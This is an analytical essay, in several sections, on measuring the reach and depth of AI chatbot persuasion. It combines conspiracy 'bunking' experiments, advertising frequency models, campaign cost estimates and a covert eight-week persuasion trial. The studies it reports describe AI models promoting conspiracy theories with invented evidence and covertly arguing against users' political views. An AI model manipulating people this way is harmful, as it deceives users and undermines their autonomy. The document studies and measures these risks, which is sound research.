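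Even those extra 6 percentage points don't prove that the chatbot moved anyone by 20 points. With the errors described above, a conversation that moved everybody by 5 points would raise the share from 8% to about 14%, because some people whose answers were already drifting upwards would now pass the 20-point mark. If everyone moved equally, the treated group's distribution would have the same shape as the control group's, shifted by a few points. A longer tail on one side suggests that some people moved much further than others.

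### Similar averages with different tails

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference between two kinds of persuasion with nearly the same average effect. Its four experiments involved 3,996 American adults. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and stayed in the study only if they rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the comparison unfair. They then randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). Participants sent four or five messages on average and then rated the theory again.

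In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Bunking raised belief by an average of 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But debunking moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with only 7% for bunking.

The bunking average relied more than the debunking average on smaller shifts among many people. In the debunking group, the 16% each moved at least 40 points, so they contributed at least 0.16 × 40 = 6.4 points to the average, more than half of it. In the bunking group, nobody could rise by more than 75 points, so the 7% contributed at most about 5 of the 13.6 points.

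The scale may account for some of this. Participants began at an average of 55, and a person who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison, though they found the same pattern in the later experiments.

None of the four experiments had a neutral control group, because earlier studies had found almost no average change among people who chatted about something unrelated. That is a good reason to trust the averages but is little help with the tails, because individual ratings can rise and fall without changing a group's average. The 16% and 7% therefore include some people who would have given a very different second rating anyway. This noise should affect both groups about equally, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

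An average can also combine conversations in which the chatbot behaved differently. In the second experiment, 814 people talked with the standard GPT-4o. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9, much as in the first experiment. In the third, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but bunking raised it by only 4.6. In 15% of the bunking conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. This implies a rise of roughly 8 points in the others. The instruction therefore made the model less persuasive when it argued for a conspiracy theory, and also made it less likely to argue for one.

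The fourth experiment compared newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence. When told to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The average across the four models is a rise of about 12 points, which describes none of them well. When told to debunk the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3.

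The bunking effects were also easy to reverse, at least straight away. In the first experiment, a second chatbot corrected the false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started.

### Who moves most

Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments to find out which kinds of people AI moves most. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict larger or smaller effects. For each kind of person, they estimated the gap between the belief change after bunking and the change after debunking. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter.

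People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less, so heavy use does not indicate susceptibility. More educated people were slightly harder to move, but political views, age, race and religiosity had no reliable association with how far people moved. The gap also varied by topic, at 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for an alleged cover-up at Area 51, an American military base.

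Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in their title, *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. They had 770 Italians talk with a language model once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Most people who began with strong convictions kept them. Trust in language models best predicted how much participants said their opinions had changed, and agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change.

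The evidence for "only" is weak. People who trust AI may be readier to credit it with changing their minds. The study also had no group that talked with something other than an AI, so it is impossible to know how much of the typical week-to-week change in participants' ratings, about 10 points, was noise. The conspiracy experiments, which measured belief directly, are evidence against it. In the 2024 experiments, the estimated reduction in belief ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points across subgroups, so belief fell on average even in the most resistant subgroup. Susceptibility seems to be a matter of degree. These figures are subgroup averages, though, and two people with the same profile may respond quite differently.

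### Changing sides and changing conviction

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured both whether people changed sides and how far their views moved. In the study, 304 Americans judged factual claims and opinions on a 0 to 100 slider before and after reading an AI's response. The slider could not rest on 50, so everyone had to take a side. A person who moved from 49 to 51 would change sides but hardly change their mind, while a person who moved from 95 to 55 would lose most of their conviction and still count as a supporter.

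In 21.0% of trials, participants switched to the AI's side. They disagreed with the AI at the start in only about 43% of trials, so nearly half of those who could have switched did. In another 28.7% of all trials, participants already agreed with the AI and became more convinced, and in 9.0% they kept an opposing view but held it less strongly. An average shift counts all three as persuasion, although only the first changes how many people are on each side.

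In 19.3% of trials, participants moved away from the AI's position. Some had misunderstood which side the AI was on, and the figure drops to 12.2% when moves are measured against the position they thought it had taken. Even a one-point move counted, and there was no control group, so some of these moves may be noise. But some participants also switched to the side opposite the AI, which the net change doesn't show. The share of participants on the AI's side rose by about 16 percentage points on average, while 21% switched towards it, so participants must have switched away in about 5% of trials.

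The two measures also gave different results for the AI's tone. Neutral responses produced larger average shifts than hedged ones and led more people to change sides. Highly confident responses also produced larger average shifts than hedged ones (13.2 points compared with 10.6), but they did not clearly lead more people to change sides. A confident tone seems to have worked mainly by changing how strongly people held the views they kept, so counting only changes of side would have missed this effect.

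## Counting an audience: reach, frequency and response curves

Experiments on paid participants can't measure breadth, but advertisers have had to estimate audiences for decades, usually before spending the money. Their methods are a useful starting point for AI persuasion. Alongside reach they use *frequency*, the average number of exposures among the people reached. Multiplying the two gives *gross rating points*:

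gross rating points = reach in per cent × frequency

One rating point is one exposure for every hundred people in the population. A campaign with 200 rating points might show an advertisement to everybody twice, to half the population four times, or to a tenth of the population twenty times.

Averages also mislead within a single campaign. *Effective Frequency* (Naples, 1979), a review for the Association of National Advertisers, reproduces a typical four-week schedule on American prime-time television. The schedule totalled 240 rating points and reached 76.7% of adults an average of 3.1 times. But 22.2% of adults saw the advertisement once, 17.3% saw it twice, and only about 37% saw it three times or more, including a few who saw it twelve times.

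Even these exposures are partly assumed, because television ratings counted sets that were switched on, whether or not anyone was in the room. Naples cites a St Louis study in which, for every 100 homes tuned to a programme, only 59 housewives were watching in the daytime and 63 in the evening. Researchers use the term *opportunity to see* for a contact in which the person was at least in front of the set when the advertisement ran, though not necessarily paying attention to it.

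### How exposures spread across people

To go beyond averages, a planner needs the whole distribution, meaning the share of people with no exposures, one exposure, two, and so on. Suppose an advertisement has *n* placements and each person has some fixed probability of seeing any one of them. If that probability were the same for everybody, the number of exposures would follow the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a weighted coin. But some people watch television all evening and others hardly ever do. The *beta-binomial* model allows for this by giving each person their own probability, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average probability is α / (α + β), and the chance that a randomly chosen person has exactly *k* exposures is:

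P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* placements out of *n*, and B is the beta function, which any statistics package can compute. The share of people with no exposures at all is easier to work out by hand:

P(0) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that someone who has missed every placement so far will also miss the next one. The fractions rise slowly towards 1 because the people not yet reached are increasingly those who rarely look.

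If a campaign has ten placements and the average probability of seeing each one is 0.2, the average person has two exposures and the campaign has 200 rating points. If everyone is equally likely to see each placement, 0.8¹⁰ or about 11% of people miss all ten. Reach is 89% and frequency is 2 / 0.89, or 2.2. If habits differ, with α = 0.5 and β = 2, the average probability is still 0.2, but the share who miss all ten is 2/2.5 × 3/3.5 × … × 11/11.5, or about 39%. Reach falls to 61% and frequency rises to 3.3.

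| Number of exposures | Share of people, equal habits | Share of people, differing habits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 38.8% |
| 1 | 26.8% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 30.2% | 11.9% |
| 3 or 4 | 28.9% | 15.6% |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 16.1% |

When people's habits differ, the 16% with five or more exposures receive 53% of all exposures. Buying more placements in the same programmes would mostly give those same people more exposures.

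Danaher (1987), in *Predicting Magazine Audiences with a Loglinear Model*, traces the use of the beta-binomial model for audiences to a method that Metheringham published in 1964, which later researchers found to overestimate reach. One correction adds a group of loyal readers who see every issue and applies the beta-binomial only to everyone else. Changes in people's habits also make the model less accurate over longer periods. According to *A Nonstationary Model of Binary Choice Applied to Media Exposure*, the beta-binomial estimates exposure counts very well, but its long-term projections have consistent biases, which a version with changing probabilities can correct.

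The vocabulary is also inconsistent. Danaher uses "effective reach" for the average number of exposures per person, which is equivalent to rating points, while many planners use it for the share of people who have had some minimum number of exposures.

### From exposures to a total shift

The distribution shows who saw what, but not what difference it made. For that, planners use a *response curve*, written r(k), which gives how far a person moves after *k* exposures. Somebody with no exposures doesn't move, so r(0) = 0. Combining the two gives the total shift:

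total shift = population × Σ P(k) × r(k)

The sum runs over every possible number of exposures. It equals the number of people reached multiplied by their average shift, which depends on how the exposures are distributed among them. *The Power of Reach and Frequency In the Age of Digital Advertising* describes planning methods from 1994 onwards that likewise weight each level of exposure by the probability that it will affect a consumer.

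Suppose a campaign can afford 12 exposures. It could give one each to 12 people or three each to 4 people. If the first exposure moves someone by 1 scale point, the second by another 0.5 and the third by another 0.25, then spreading the exposures produces 12 × 1 = 12 points and concentrating them produces 4 × 1.75 = 7. Spreading does better here because the first exposure has the largest effect on each person. If instead the first two exposures have no effect and the third moves the person by 2 points, spreading produces 0 points and concentrating produces 4 × 2 = 8.

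The same logic applies to the two audiences with 200 rating points. This table gives the average shift across the whole population, including people the campaign never reached.

| Response curve | Equal habits | Differing habits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points for every exposure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 point for the first exposure, then half as much for each further one | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| Nothing until the third exposure, then 2 points in all | 0.64 | 0.63 |
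| Nothing until the fourth exposure, then 2 points in all | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Rating points are enough to predict the total only in the first row, where the curve is a straight line. With diminishing returns, the even audience yields over a third more than the uneven one. With a threshold at four exposures, the uneven audience yields nearly twice as much as the even one. With a threshold at three, the two yield almost the same, because about 32% of people reach three exposures in either case. A threshold therefore favours concentration only if it lies above what an evenly spread campaign would deliver anyway.

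Wurm and Liu (2023), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Media Mix Model Incorporating Reach and Frequency Data*, note that the statistical models companies use to judge their advertising usually rely on total impressions by region, and so ignore how many times each person saw the advertisement. Estimating AI influence by multiplying total conversations by an average effect would similarly ignore how many conversations each person had.

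### The argument over three exposures

Planners have disagreed for half a century about which curve is right. In a 1972 talk that Naples quotes, Herbert Krugman of General Electric proposed that three exposures to a television commercial were enough. At the first, viewers ask "What is it?" At the second, they ask "What of it?" and decide whether the product matters to them. The third reminds them, but they also begin to lose interest. Krugman held that psychologically there is no fourth exposure, because every later one repeats the third.

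Many planners turned this into a rule that anyone who had seen an advertisement fewer than three times was a wasted contact. But Krugman meant that most viewers stop at "What is it?" every time until the day they need the product, when the twenty-third showing can work on them as if it were the second. Planners can't tell from a count of contacts which stage someone has reached. Chris Sloane, a consultant quoted in an Advertising Research Foundation article, makes the same complaint about how planners read Krugman.

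Krugman drew on laboratory work and one field study. In the laboratory, Robert Grass of DuPont had viewers work a device to keep a commercial playing, and their attention peaked at two to four showings. In the field study, Colin McDonald had 255 London housewives keep diaries for 13 weeks in 1966 of what they bought, read and watched. McDonald looked at each time a shopper switched to or from a brand. If advertising had no effect, about half of those switches should have been towards the brand. The share was 49.5% when the shopper had had no more than one opportunity to see the brand's advertising since the last purchase, and 54.1% when there had been two or more. Three opportunities seemed to do no better than two.

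That difference is fairly small, it comes from 255 people, and nobody had randomly assigned the advertising. Comparing switches in and out of the same brand removes a lot of bias because it leaves out people who always or never buy the brand. But as Naples acknowledges, McDonald didn't account for prices or for competitors' share of advertising. If a brand cut its price in the weeks when it advertised heavily, the diaries would show the same pattern.

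Naples concluded in 1979 that the best frequency was at least three exposures between one purchase and the next. In several of the studies in the same book, however, exposures beyond the third kept adding to advertising's effect, though by smaller amounts, and the effect did not decline even at eleven or more exposures in four weeks. The response curves also differed by brand. For one small brand, the chance of a purchase rose in nearly a straight line with each exposure, while for a dominant brand it rose quickly and then went flat. Naples recommended that every brand run its own experiments, which is hard to reconcile with applying the three-exposure figure to all brands.

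### The case for reach

From the 1990s, an opposing school called *recency planning* gained ground. Its supporters want an advertisement to reach as many people as possible shortly before they buy, and care little how often each person has already seen it. The Advertising Research Foundation's article says the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre, expresses this view most fully. The institute holds that reach matters more than frequency and that continuous advertising works better than bursts separated by long gaps. In the trade press, The Media Leader's *2 lessons from the rule of three* describes the practical choice as whether to maximise the share of people reached at least three times or the share reached at least once.

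The case for reach depends on the shape of the response curve. If the first exposure has the largest effect, each exposure should go to someone new. *The Power of Reach and Frequency* reports that response curves in practice do tend to show continually diminishing returns. McDonald's diaries also fit the recency half of the argument, because advertising had a stronger effect when seen in the last four days before a purchase.

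Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure different outcomes. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that attitudes towards what was advertised were most favourable at about ten exposures, and that recall was still rising linearly at eight. Naples reports a study by the research firm Gallup & Robinson in which four exposures in one evening produced 3.2 times as much correct recall as one, so recall can rise almost in proportion to exposure. But people can remember an advertisement without being persuaded by it, and a planner who drew the response curve from recall would repeat the message too often if attitudes or purchases levelled off sooner. The experiments in the meta-analysis also took place in controlled settings, where people are more likely to pay attention to the tenth showing than at home.

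Randomised tests of television advertising partly support the view that repetition often adds little. *Case Studies in Advertising*, a textbook chapter, summarises about 389 tests by Lodish and colleagues (1995), in which researchers showed different advertising to different cable households and tracked their purchases. In about half of the tests of heavier advertising, sales did not increase significantly. Well-known products may already have been on the flat part of their response curve. Some of those tests may also have missed effects too small for them to detect.

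### Why frequent viewers mislead

Online platforms record every impression of an advertisement, but these records alone don't show whether repetition works. Lewis, Rao and Reiley explain why in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*. People who see an advertisement many times spend more time online, and they may buy more online whether or not they see it. Suppose an advertisement has no effect. Light users see it twice and 1% of them open an account, while heavy users see it twenty times and 3% of them do. A chart of sign-up rates against exposures would slope upwards, and a careless analyst would read it as proof that repetition works.

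In an MIT doctoral thesis, Lewis (2010) got round this with a natural experiment on Yahoo's front page, where the number of times people saw an advertisement varied for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. He measured clicks and new accounts. Some campaigns lost much of their effect after one or two impressions. Others showed constant returns even after fifty, meaning that the last impression had as much effect as the first.

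Lewis also ran the naive comparison, and it was wrong in both directions. For some campaigns it showed increasing returns, which would have been a reason to show many ads to a small group, but the better method found increasing returns for none of them. For many others the naive comparison showed diminishing returns when there was little or no *wear-out*, the loss of effect that comes with repetition. The unpredictability of the error matters more here than its size, because an analyst couldn't apply a standard correction.

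Simon Business School's *What Advertisers Need to Know About Turning Online Advertising into Store Traffic* (2015) describes a later experiment in which Garrett Johnson, Lewis and David Reiley deliberately varied frequency. They ran two consecutive week-long campaigns on Yahoo for a national retailer, aimed at three million consumers. One group saw the retailer's advertisements, a control group saw unrelated ones, and a third group saw an equal mixture of the two.

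Some people browse enough to see 20 advertisements in these slots. In the full group all 20 are the retailer's, in the half group about 10 are, and in the control group none are. Assignment to the groups is random, so comparing these people across groups gives three points on a response curve for the same kind of person. If 20 advertisements raised sales by less than twice as much as 10 did, the retailer would do better to show 10 each to twice as many such people.

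Sales rose by about 4%, or 3.6% in what appears to be the published version of the study, *When Less Is More*. Repeated exposure had strong benefits among users who saw up to 50 advertisements in two weeks. This is evidence against a general limit of three, but it doesn't show that the fiftieth advertisement had as much effect as the first. The gains were largest among the retailer's best customers and people living near a store. Using a single r(k) for everyone is therefore another simplification, and a risky one if the people with the most exposures also respond differently from the rest.

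The two Yahoo studies together show that neither school's view holds in general. Diminishing returns are a sensible default when nothing is known about a message, but some campaigns plainly don't follow them. Finding the total shift therefore requires measuring the response curve for the message, audience and outcome in question.

### What counts as an exposure to a chatbot

To apply the formula to a chatbot, an analyst must first choose a unit for *k*, such as conversations or turns. In the 2025 British policy experiments, the average conversation lasted seven turns and moved people by about 9 points. That can be counted as one exposure of 9 points or seven exposures of about 1.3 points each. Either unit works as long as the audience figures and the response curve both use it. Multiplying the effect of a whole conversation by the number of turns in a company's logs would overstate the total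 about sevenfold.

Passing remarks are harder to measure. Someone who asks for help with a tax form may get a sentence on whether the tax is fair. This counts as an exposure, but an experiment that spends nine minutes on a single policy doesn't measure the remark's effect, which is probably much smaller. Still, for an assistant that people use every day, such remarks could easily outnumber full political conversations, and breadth would then depend mainly on them. Conversations and remarks therefore need separate counts and response curves.

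The leading AI systems have 700 million weekly users, but that figure measures the reach of the products, not of any particular message. To estimate a message's reach, an analyst would need to know how many conversations involve the topic, how often the system takes a side in them, and whether the user reads that part of the answer. A long reply on a screen, like a commercial in a room with the television on, provides only an opportunity to see the message.

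Chatbot use is probably very uneven, like television viewing. In the Meta advertising trial, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the offer of a conversation wrote at least two messages, so for a chatbot built to persuade, the share of people with no exposures could be very large. An everyday assistant may also have a group of constant users, like the loyal readers in the magazine model. Its developer can count conversations directly instead of relying on a beta-binomial, but logs record accounts, and one person may have several or share one with family.

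This unevenness could greatly change the total. Suppose people in a town have 1,000 conversations about a referendum with a chatbot that takes a side, and each person's first conversation moves them by 9 points. If 1,000 people have one conversation each, the total shift is 9,000 points. If 100 people have ten each, and each later conversation adds half as much as the one before, each person moves by about 18 points and the total is about 1,800.

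The halving is an assumption, but the curve must flatten at some point. At a steady 9 points per conversation, a person who began at 50 would reach the top of the scale during the sixth conversation. The British comparison of a minute's reading with a full chat is also tentative evidence of diminishing returns within a single conversation, though a message and a conversation differ in more than length.

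There is little direct evidence on repeated conversations. The Italian study tested weekly conversations but had no comparison group. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less than other people did. If that holds more widely, the people who talk to AI most are also the hardest to persuade, and multiplying the number of conversations by an average effect would overstate the total effect even if the response curve were a straight line.

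### Where the comparison with advertising breaks down

The tenth showing of a commercial is the same as the first. Naples attributed wear-out to a campaign's content rather than to frequency itself, which makes sense if people tire of hearing the same thing. A chatbot can make a new argument each time or return to an objection the user raised last week, so its response curve may stay steep for longer than a commercial's. The curve may also flatten sooner, if the chatbot answers the main objection in the first conversation and has little left to add. We can't determine which from advertising research, because the messages it studies don't respond to their audience.

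The formula counts exposures regardless of when they happened, which further complicates the comparison. Planners usually deal with this by fixing a period such as four weeks. Naples describes a 1959 study in which Hubert Zielske mailed the same 13 advertisements to two groups of women, one weekly and the other every four weeks. Recall in the weekly group climbed much higher and then fell steeply, while recall in the other group rose gradually over the year.

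Shifts from AI conversations fade too. Suppose two fifths of a 9-point shift remains after a month, and a second conversation adds another 9 points whenever it happens. Two conversations on the same day leave a shift of about 7 points a month later. If the second conversation happens at the end of the month instead, the total shift immediately afterwards is nearly 13 points. A campaign trying to win a vote would therefore want the conversations close to polling day, as the recency planners would advise.

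The most serious difference is that users decide how long a conversation lasts and whether to have another. A person who is warming to an argument may keep going, but so may a person who thinks it is nonsense and wants to say so. A chart of opinion change against number of turns would mix the effect of the turns with people's reasons for continuing, and Lewis's results suggest that the error could be in either direction. Researchers could avoid it by using a half group like the one in the Yahoo experiment. With users' consent, a chatbot would argue for one side in all of the conversations where an issue came up, in a random half of them, or in none, depending on the user's group.

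Even then, exposure would depend partly on the effects of earlier exposures. Someone who enjoyed the first conversation may come back, while someone who felt pushed may close the account. The beta-binomial assumes that each person's probability of exposure stays fixed. That is reasonable for television, because a commercial rarely does much to change how often people watch, but a chatbot's persuasion can change how often people talk to it. To estimate the total shift, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, including those who stopped using the chatbot, and record both their conversations and their opinions.

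## Getting people to listen: take-up, cost and field results

Outside a survey, nobody has to talk to a persuasive chatbot. A campaign has to buy people's attention, and most of those it approaches will ignore it. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost in 2025, in the study that included the tuition experiment. They put it at $48 to $74 per voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 for a video advertisement. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives the published range as $48 to $75 and takes it as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. But the chatbot comes out cheaper mostly because of one assumption about how well advertisements work in the field, and under more plausible values the advertisement is cheaper.

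### The inputs

The calculation is a single division:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of one contact / rise in support per contact

A "persuaded voter" here is one additional supporter of a policy, after subtracting anyone the message drove away. The researchers put the rise in support at about 5 percentage points, the effect that remained five weeks after the tuition experiment. The chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher had each raised support by about 13 points at first, and both effects had faded to about 5. Roughly 38% of the initial effect on the yes-or-no question persisted, compared with 57% on the index of attitudes.

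The three-minute video was much longer than a normal political advertisement, so the researchers ran a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policy issues, that compared a newer chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again had no advantage. Since depth was equal, any difference in cost must come from the price of a contact and how much of the effect remains outside the survey.

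The researchers estimated the cost of a conversation by advertising a chat on Meta's platforms, first offering no payment and then offering $1. They also worked out the cost on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation.

| Recruitment | Spending | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
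| Meta advertisement, no payment | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $96.35 on advertising, $168 on gift cards | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Payment, fees and running the model | Priced individually | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is the cost per conversation divided by 0.05. The $53 figure favors the chatbot because it counts all 102 people who wrote at least one message. The median conversation in the tuition experiment had four turns and about 98 words from the participant, so someone who types one line and leaves doesn't get the same treatment. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least twice raises the cost to about $73.

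For the video, the researchers used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. According to Google's data, these cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, but campaign practitioners reported paying about $50 in the 2024 election. The researchers used the practitioners' figure, which works out to about 5 cents per showing. They assumed that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its 5-percentage-point survey effect when it interrupts somebody who wanted to watch something else. That leaves 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005 as a fraction, and $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

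### One per cent or fourteen

The 1% is the lowest estimate from a survey. The researchers asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive on YouTube, and 12 answered. Their median estimate was 14%, and the highest was 60%. The table shows what the advertisement would cost per persuaded voter under each estimate.

| Share of the survey effect kept | At $50 per thousand showings | At $8.10 per thousand |
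|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $16 |
| 14% | $7 | $1.16 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $0.27 |

The advertisement does better than the chatbot in every cell except the top left. The researchers assumed that a conversation in the field would have 100% of the effect measured in the survey. They acknowledge this may be too high, because the transcripts suggested that Prolific users were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta.

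There is a reasonable case for treating conversations and advertisements differently, because somebody who types a reply has probably read the message, while a video can play with nobody watching. But the cheapest conversation costs about 48 times as much as one showing of the advertisement, and both start from the same 5-point effect in the survey. Conversations are therefore cheaper per persuaded voter only if they keep at least 48 times as large a share of that effect in the field as advertisements do. The researchers assumed a ratio of 100. If advertisements keep 14%, a conversation would have to be nearly seven times as effective in the field as it was in the survey to match them on cost.

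The 14% is also uncertain. It is a guess by twelve people, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts were overconfident about how persuasive messages would be. An advertisement that still raised support by 0.7 percentage points five weeks after a single showing would be remarkably effective. The true share may well be far below 14%, but the advertisement is cheaper as long as the share exceeds about 2%.

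In Chen and colleagues' follow-up study, newer chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points immediately after the conversation. If that effect fades at the same rate as the older chatbot's, about 7.8 points would remain after five weeks, and the cost on Prolific would drop from $48 to about $31, still more than four times the $7 for an advertisement.

The researchers do call the calculation a bounding exercise. They chose assumptions that favoured the chatbot and still concluded that chatbots did not pose a much greater threat than existing campaign methods. More realistic assumptions strengthen that conclusion but undermine the claim that chatbots are cheaper.

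Winning a vote would cost much more than winning a policy supporter, whether through conversations or advertisements, because votes are much harder to change than views on tuition fees. If a conversation changed vote choice by 2 percentage points, about as much as in the 2024 American election experiment, and a third of that change lasted, each vote would cost about $360 at the Prolific price.

### The average across everyone who saw the offer

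Even a cheap method is of limited use to a campaign that runs out of people to recruit. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States. If all of them talked with the chatbot, the campaign would gain 5,500 additional supporters under the researchers' assumptions.

Meta has a far larger audience but very low take-up. Of the 8,253 users who saw the paid offer, 0.9% wrote at least two messages. If each of them moved as much as the survey participants did, support rose by about 0.044 percentage points (0.9% × 5) across everyone who saw the offer. The YouTube advertisement's assumed effect is nearly the same, at 0.05 points per viewer. At the median expert's 14%, the advertisement's effect would be 0.7 points, about 16 times the chatbot's.

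Chen and colleagues project 57,000 additional supporters if 130 million American adults saw the Meta offer, and 21,000 from a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people. The Meta total is larger only because the audience is about three times as big. At 14%, the YouTube campaign would gain 294,000. For the Meta projection, the researchers assume that 130 million people would respond as the first 8,253 did. They warn that this may be an upper limit because their advertisement came from a university, and universities tend to get higher survey response rates than other sponsors.

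### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that people already use doesn't need to advertise for conversations. It could instead slip an argument into the conversations they start themselves. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment on this, posted in November 2026. Joshua Kalla had also worked on the cost estimate. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for eight weeks:

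- One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- A comparison group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The 21 points are close to the 20.3 that newer chatbots achieved on tuition fees, so open persuasion worked about as well here as in ordinary survey experiments. Kalla concludes that such experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

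The covert result of 0.034 standard deviations has more than one possible explanation, because it is an average over the whole group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the topic came up with one user in ten and the other nine didn't move, the average shift among people who heard the argument would be 0.34 standard deviations, about as deep as the shift from the open conversation. If the topic came up with everyone, covert argument has very little effect.

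If exposure was rare, a company could get a much larger effect by steering users towards the policy, or by choosing a subject that people raise every day. Steering would achieve little if exposure was already common. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many conversations the policy came up in and how long the chatbot spent on it each time.

Fading may also account for some of the gap. A user persuaded in the second week had six weeks to return to their earlier view, whereas the open conversation came at the end. In the 2025 British policy experiments, about two fifths of the effect remained after a month, so fading could plausibly have halved the covert effect, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

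The design also makes the result harder to apply to an election. The covert chatbot argued against each person's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A company that wanted the policy to pass would argue only for it, and could convert only people who didn't already support it. If half its users already did, a 1-point effect among the rest would be about half a point across all users.

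### How much take-up open persuasion needs

Kalla's results let us compare a deep effect on the few people who accept an invitation with a small effect on every user. If a share *t* of users accept an open conversation and move as much as Kalla's participants did, the average shift across all users is 21 × *t* percentage points. Covert argument, which needs no invitation, produces an average shift of 1 point. The two are equal when *t* = 1/21, or about 4.8%.

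The 2025 Meta advertisement had a take-up rate of 0.9%. At that rate, an assistant with a million users would hold about 8,850 open conversations, which would produce about 1,860 additional supporters, compared with 10,000 from covert argument. Covert argument would have more than five times the total effect, despite having one twenty-first of the depth.

The 5% threshold is rough. The 1 point is rounded, and a true value anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 would put the threshold between 2.4% and 7.1%. On the attitude scale, the ratio is 0.034 / 0.36, or 9.4%. The Meta advertisement falls short of all these thresholds. An invitation inside an app that people already have open might do better, since accepting it takes less effort than following an advertisement to an unfamiliar chatbot.

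However, the true covert effect could be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations, far larger than the estimated effect of 0.034. Adjusting for people's earlier ratings would narrow the margin, but the result could exclude zero only if those ratings predicted the later ones extremely well.

In that case the 5% threshold means little. If covert argument has no effect, open persuasion does better at any take-up above zero. At the upper end of that rough margin, covert argument would move people by about 0.12 standard deviations, and open persuasion would match it only if a third of all users accepted. No unsolicited offer has come close to that. Multiplying 1 percentage point by the 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems to forecast 7 million converts would be especially careless,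 because the 1 point may be noise.

A result indistinguishable from zero would not prove that covert persuasion is harmless. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would correspond to between 3 and 7 percentage points on the policy question, which would be a very large effect if a popular assistant had it on all its users. The experiment makes it very unlikely that covert argument on this policy has as deep an effect, on average across users, as the open conversation. But it can't distinguish an average effect of zero from one of a percentage point or two.

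The two methods are also available to different people. Any campaign can buy advertisements that invite voters to chat, but arguing covertly with everyone who uses an assistant requires control of the assistant, which in practice only its developer or someone who has tampered with it would have. A low risk from campaigns therefore doesn't imply a low risk from developers, or the reverse.

### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

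American campaigns tried another way to start conversations in 2026. *Campaign text messages could soon get more effective — and annoying* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that sound like a candidate and text voters personalised messages. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns give the bots approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The bots can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

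Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, adopted AI bots despite being "personally pretty against AI". Parsi told CBS News that the bots were another way of making people feel listened to. They can appeal to a campaign with few volunteers, even if most of the messages go unanswered.

Most attempts to engage voters seem to go unanswered. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign that got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 targeted.

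This figure comes from one campaign, and others may have done better or worse. It is also hard to know how much attention the replies represent, because a reply can be a request to stop and an hour of texting may consist mostly of gaps between messages. Still, 1.7% is the same order of magnitude as the 1.2% of users who wrote at least one message in response to the Meta advertisement, even though the two approaches were different and more than a year apart.

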